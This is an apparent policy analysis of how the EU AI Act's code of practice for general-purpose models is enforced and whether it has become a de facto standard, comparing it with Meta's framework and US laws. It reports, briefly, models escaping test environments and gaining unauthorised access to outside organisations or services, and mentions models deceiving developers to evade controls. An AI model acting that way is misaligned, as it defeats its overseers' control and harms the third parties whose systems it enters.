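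The code requires signatories' Frameworks to take account of internal models, which the Act does not clearly require. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised to consider the risks of these models. But if the Court of Justice read the exemption broadly, a company that broke this promise would not have infringed the Act, and the Commission could not fine it.

The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, and EU law does not allow a penalty heavier than the one in force when the conduct took place. The Commission would therefore struggle to fine OpenAI for the escape itself, or for a report that was a few days late in July. It would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August. If the RubyGems incident was serious, for example, OpenAI was still failing to report it in September.

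### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has pursued the incidents despite these doubts. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the two cases the first test of the rules' limits.

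The AI Office sent these requests after it decided that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Both companies have signed the code, and they received formal questions despite the Commission's promise of a more cooperative approach to signatories.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

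The question about changes could help the Commission avoid the dispute over testing. An unreleased model's escape during a test is evidence of what related models can do, including those already on the market. The code requires a company to update its Model Report if an incident undermines its reasons for accepting a released model's risks. A company that learned in July that its models could break out of a secure environment, but didn't change its assessment of the models it was selling, would be vulnerable under Article 55 even if the exemption covered the test.

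*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

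A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, findings of infringement or fines against any provider under these rules.

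## Whether the code has become a de facto standard

A voluntary code becomes a de facto standard when firms with no duty to follow it have to match it anyway. Companies that have not signed the code are a better test of this than the number of signatures, because signatories chose to follow it. For non-signatories, the code is a de facto standard if the AI Office judges them by it, if they copy it, or if they have no other realistic way to show that they comply with Article 55.

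Calling the code a de facto standard could mean that the AI Office compares companies with it, that companies copy it, or that there is no other way to comply. Each claim needs different evidence. Officials' statements can show that the Office uses the code for comparison, but only a decision about a non-signatory would show what happens to a company that departs from it. Copying is hard to prove because the code drew on companies' policies, so a firm's practices may resemble the code only because they resemble its competitors' practices. If the Office accepted even one company's own methods, the code would not be the only way to comply.

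### How the AI Office uses the code

MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, published the day Meta refused, reports that the Commission called the code the benchmark for demonstrating compliance. The Commission's suggestion that non-signatories submit a gap analysis fits that description, because a company that rejects the code would still discuss its compliance in the code's terms.

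Mätzler describes the AI Office as expecting providers, by August 2026, to have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act is looser, because it lets providers comply with Articles 53 and 55 another way. Under the Act, a company can argue that its own staff test well enough, but if it has to comply with the Safety and Security chapter another way, it needs a substitute for external evaluators. Mätzler was summarising, so his phrase isn't official policy, but he represents providers before the Office and this is how he understood its requests.

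Most of the pressure to follow the code probably comes in private. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, a series of discussions about how a provider assesses and reduces risk. The Office uses its formal powers when these discussions are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, so the Office's small staff has spent a year reading documents in the code's format. Officials who are used to reading Model Reports will naturally ask other companies for the same information.

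The Commission has also begun to treat the code much like legislation. Its report on Commitment 8 interprets the text with the methods lawyers use for statutes, and the published summary describes what the measures require of "providers", although only signatories have accepted them. Campaigners have begun to do the same. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask EU leaders to ensure that both the Act and the code are "fully enforced", although the Commission can enforce only the Act.

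None of this shows that a company has been worse off for not signing the code. The Commission warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information, but the best-known requests so far went to signatories. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Press reports on the Commission's questions about such incidents name OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta. The Commission doesn't publish a list of recipients, so it may have questioned Meta privately, but there is no public evidence that it has treated Meta more harshly than signatories.

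### The missing harmonised standard

The code would matter less if companies could instead use a harmonised standard, which would also give them a presumption of conformity. However, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that in November 2025 the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the code first. Companies might therefore have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission has given no public sign of requesting such a standard since.

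This delay is in tension with Article 40 of the Act, under which the Commission must request standards "without undue delay" (as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). For general-purpose models it must do so only "as applicable", which gives it some room to wait. Waiting is also sensible while test methods are immature, but it means the code lacks competition partly because the Commission has chosen to wait.

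The delay could also give the code's content more legal force later. If the Commission bases its request for a standard on experience with the code, the committees will probably start from the code's measures. Companies that refused the code in 2025 could then find much of it in a standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity. They could still comply by other means, but following the standard would bring a greater advantage than following the code does now.

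A company that hasn't signed the code could cite other general guidance, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards institute. These would support part of its case because they help a company organise its work. But they don't specify how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or when to hold the model back, so the company would have to develop those tests and criteria itself, which is the hardest part.

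### How the leading companies move the bar

The code's standard can change after July 2025, because best practice depends on what providers accept, including providers that have not signed. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted a better test of a model's hacking ability, Mistral would find it harder to call an older test "appropriate".

One company's new method can spread in the same way. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the code encourages alternatives that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", and that signatories recognise that such methods merit consideration for wider adoption. Suppose a developer shows that an automated test finds as many dangerous abilities in two days as experts find in 20. The developer can use the faster test, and the AI Office may soon ask other companies why they aren't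 using it too.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so even non-signatories such as Meta can't use outdated tests. The common standard for testing therefore comes largely from the law. The code adds more where the Act is vaguer, for example by describing the attackers that companies must protect their models against.

Leading developers can also weaken the standard, as with their retreat from promises to pause unilaterally. If they all stop making a promise, it is hard to call that promise accepted practice. The code's requirement of the "state of the art" limits this effect, but much more for test methods than for willingness to pause, because no research result can establish that pausing is the state of the art.

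### Contracts and courts

Customers could spread the code's requirements without any action by the Commission. Mishcon de Reya notes that signatories must give downstream providers technical documentation within 14 days of a request, and expects this to affect the terms those firms negotiate. A bank that gets such documents from one model developer may well demand them from others, including those that haven't signed the code.

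It is more plausible that buyers would demand the documentation described in the Transparency chapter than the systemic-risk measures. A bank wants to know whether a model will work reliably in its own product. It has much less reason to insist on a safety margin for the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, because the harm would fall mainly on other people. Government buyers might care more, but there is little public evidence so far that governments or companies make adherence to the code a condition of purchase.

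The code could also become a de facto standard through the courts. A person suing an AI developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and could point to the code as evidence of what careful developers do, whether or not the developer had signed it. Following the code would not guarantee a defence, since courts can find a whole industry too careless. In a well-known 1932 case, an American appeals court held a tugboat company at fault for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet general custom.

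The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. The code is voluntary, so breaching it would not by itself trigger this presumption. A claimant could still use the code to argue that the developer infringed Article 55 or that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. No known judgment relies on the code in this way, so the courts are so far only a possible source of pressure to follow it.

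### What Meta did without signing

Meta is the most useful test case because it publicly rejected the code and continues to develop advanced models. On 8 April 2026, it announced a stricter version of its safety policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The earlier version focused on models that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The new one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, applies when a model would "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios, so Meta can no longer dismiss a danger just because a competitor's model poses it too.

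In outline, the policy looks much like a Framework under the code:

| | The code | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Levels of danger | Measurable tiers | "Moderate or lower", "high" and "critical", based on how far a model helps to bring about a threat scenario |
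| Outside testers | Normally required before release | Involved "where appropriate" |
| Report on each model | Full text to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | Published, with redactions |
| Risk monitoring | Ideally by an executive who does not run research or products | By a director who answers to the Chief AI Officer |
| Review | At least every 12 months | At least annually |

Meta has applied this policy to released models. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind its decision to launch the first Muse model. For the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found "high" risk before safeguards in areas other than loss of control. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk in every area to "moderate or lower" and released the model. A signatory's Model Report would contain much the same reasoning.

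Some details of Meta's commitments are also close to the code's. Meta promises its director of alignment and risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", and the code's Commitment 8 lists the same kinds of resource along with access to information. Meta's reports will disclose training changes that make a model's reasoning harder to follow, and the code requires Model Reports to cover such changes too.

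But Meta's policy lacks the features that would be the clearest signs of the code's influence. Its three areas do not include harmful manipulation, and it leaves external evaluation to Meta's judgement. The director who carries out the risk assessments works under the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who leads the unit that builds the models. The arrangement the code recommends is meant to prevent this kind of dependence, although Meta also has a separate internal governance team and board oversight.

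California's SB 53 better explains several other features of Meta's policy. Meta promises to protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk, wording that closely follows the Californian law. The policy also provides for reports to the authorities on risks from models Meta uses internally. SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of these risks, whereas the code does not require a separate report on internal use. Meta has to obey SB 53 but can ignore the code, so it makes sense that its policy reflects the law more clearly.

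Meta's policy resembles the code, but there is therefore little proof that it borrowed from it. The similarity does show that a large developer can refuse the code and still end up with the same basic procedure. Whether Meta's alternative satisfies Article 55 is unclear, because neither Meta nor the AI Office has published what Meta filed or how the Office assessed it.

That silence matters more now that Meta has a new model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and claimed that it matched ChatGPT and Claude at programming and professional work. If the model is as capable as Meta claims, it almost certainly has high-impact capabilities. Meta would then owe all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 once the model is on the EU market, whatever licence it chooses. Constantin writes that Meta's documentation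 duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the model's parameters, but that would be true only of an ordinary general-purpose model.

Evidence from Chinese developers gives less support to the idea that the code has become a common standard. The safety frameworks of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek got some of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. These companies would probably have scored better if every serious developer had to match the code in public, although any of them may have sent unpublished documents to the AI Office.

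### American laws and commitments

A company operating in both Europe and the United States has an incentive to write one set of safety documents for all its regulators. The more closely American rules resemble the code, the further it can spread this way.

| | The code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
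| Framework | Full text to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary | Published, with redactions |
| Report on a model | Full text to the AI Office, normally by release | Published by release, with a summary of the risk assessment |
| External evaluation | Normally required | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
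| Maximum fine | None under the code; 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the Act, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The code is stricter than California law on testing but less strict on publication. They also define incidents differently. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This applies even if nobody has been harmed, whereas the EU definition requires harm. However, a single death after a criminal misuses a model can be a serious incident under the EU definition but may not meet California's.

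New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it gives them 72 hours to report incidents. The documented borrowing in this case is from California rather than from the code. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the act as building on the Californian framework when she signed it in December 2025.

The EU's influence on California itself is much less clear. State Senator Scott Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 in early July 2025, within days of the code's publication, and attributed them to recommendations from an expert group that California's governor had convened. Drafts of the code had been public for months, so the Californians could have read them. But the code and SB 53 also both drew on policies that companies had already adopted, which is enough to explain why both require a framework and a report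 on each model.

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that emphasises independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta accepted independent audits in this plan after refusing to sign the EU code, which requires external evaluation. The difference in consequences may explain why. A company that breaks a "morally binding" promise risks embarrassment, while the AI Office can use a broken commitment under the code as evidence of an infringement. The plan also resembles the code in its emphasis on outside checks, but Duball's report does not trace this to the code.

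According to CSET, the code could spread abroad more directly because training an advanced model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe. Safeguards added for the EU may therefore reach users everywhere. This is more likely for changes to the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from its training data, than for how the model is deployed, reported on or released. A company can run stricter filters in Europe, send its Model Report only to the AI Office, or release a model later in Europe than elsewhere.

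### Objections to a voluntary code that binds

If companies have to match the code whether they sign it or not, then 13 unpaid experts wrote binding rules that the European Parliament and the Council never voted on. Meta's charge of overreach, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), would then have some merit as a criticism of the code. In 2026 the legislature could have made codes stronger, but it instead removed the Commission's power to give them general validity by implementing act. It would be troubling if the Commission achieved the same result through routine practice.

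The code adds a great deal of substance to the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Some of these measures merely explain Article 55, but others may go beyond it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* distinguishes between using a code to translate legal duties, to develop good practice, and to let companies promise more than the law requires. The AI Office can fairly expect a non-signatory to match a measure that translates a legal duty, or explain why it need not, but it can't expect the same for a voluntary extra. The final chapter doesn't mark which measures are which, so a company that submits a gap analysis may have to justify not doing something the law doesn't require.

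The evidence only partly supports this objection. The code has shifted the burden of explanation onto companies that depart from it, but the Commission has not fined or restricted any of them for doing so, and the Court of Justice could overturn a decision that treated the code as law. That protection applies only to decisions, however, so no judge will review the case if a company gives way during a compliance dialogue.

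The complaint about costs comes mostly from large companies speaking on behalf of small ones. In ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, OpenAI calls for compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups, and Meta warns of harm to European firms that build on advanced models. The Safety and Security chapter doesn't apply to most of these firms, because they use models rather than train them.

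The concern is more serious for a new developer that crosses the compute threshold. Suppose assessing one model costs €3 million. That is 0.03 per cent of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but 10 per cent for one with €30 million. The code gives smaller companies some relief but no exemption, whereas California exempts companies below a revenue limit from its heaviest duties. As computing power gets cheaper, more small companies will cross the threshold unless the Commission raises it. The objection is plausible but unproven, since there are no public figures on compliance costs so far and no known case of a small developer abandoning a model because of the code.

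There is better evidence that the code could make early practice hard to change. The Commission is holding back standards while it tests the code, and companies are building their documents and internal committees around the current text. The first review is due by summer 2027, but the AI Office will need to win signatures again, which gives it a reason to avoid changes that companies would find demanding. The code's references to the state of the art let the content of tests improve in the meantime, but they don't correct weak procedures, such as letting a company choose its own level of acceptable risk.

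That freedom leads to the opposite objection, that a de facto standard based on the code would be too soft. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because providers partly define safety by their own criteria. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving providers wide discretion and a role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Both concerns fit the record, because to the extent that the code is becoming a standard, it standardises how companies reach and explain a decision much more than how safe the result has to be.

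### The case for the code as a yardstick

The best defence is that a regulator needs something to compare companies with. Without the code, the AI Office would still have to decide whether a company's testing was good enough under Article 55, but the company would have to guess what officials expected. A developer that has never signed the code can at least see that five days is considered reasonable for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and prepare its staff to meet that deadline. The evidence supports this part of the defence well, because nothing else published so far covers the same subjects in similar detail.

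The defence that other routes remain open is weaker. The law allows them, and Meta is using one, but a company deciding today whether to sign can't look up any alternative that the AI Office has accepted, or learn why it rejected one. That makes the flexibility hard to rely on, and cautious lawyers will recommend staying close to the code.

The AI Office could change this without revising the code by publishing short, anonymized accounts of alternatives it has accepted. One might describe how a company satisfied Article 55 without using external evaluators to test its model. Companies would then know how far they could depart from the code, and outsiders could check whether the accepted alternatives were better than the code's methods or only cheaper.
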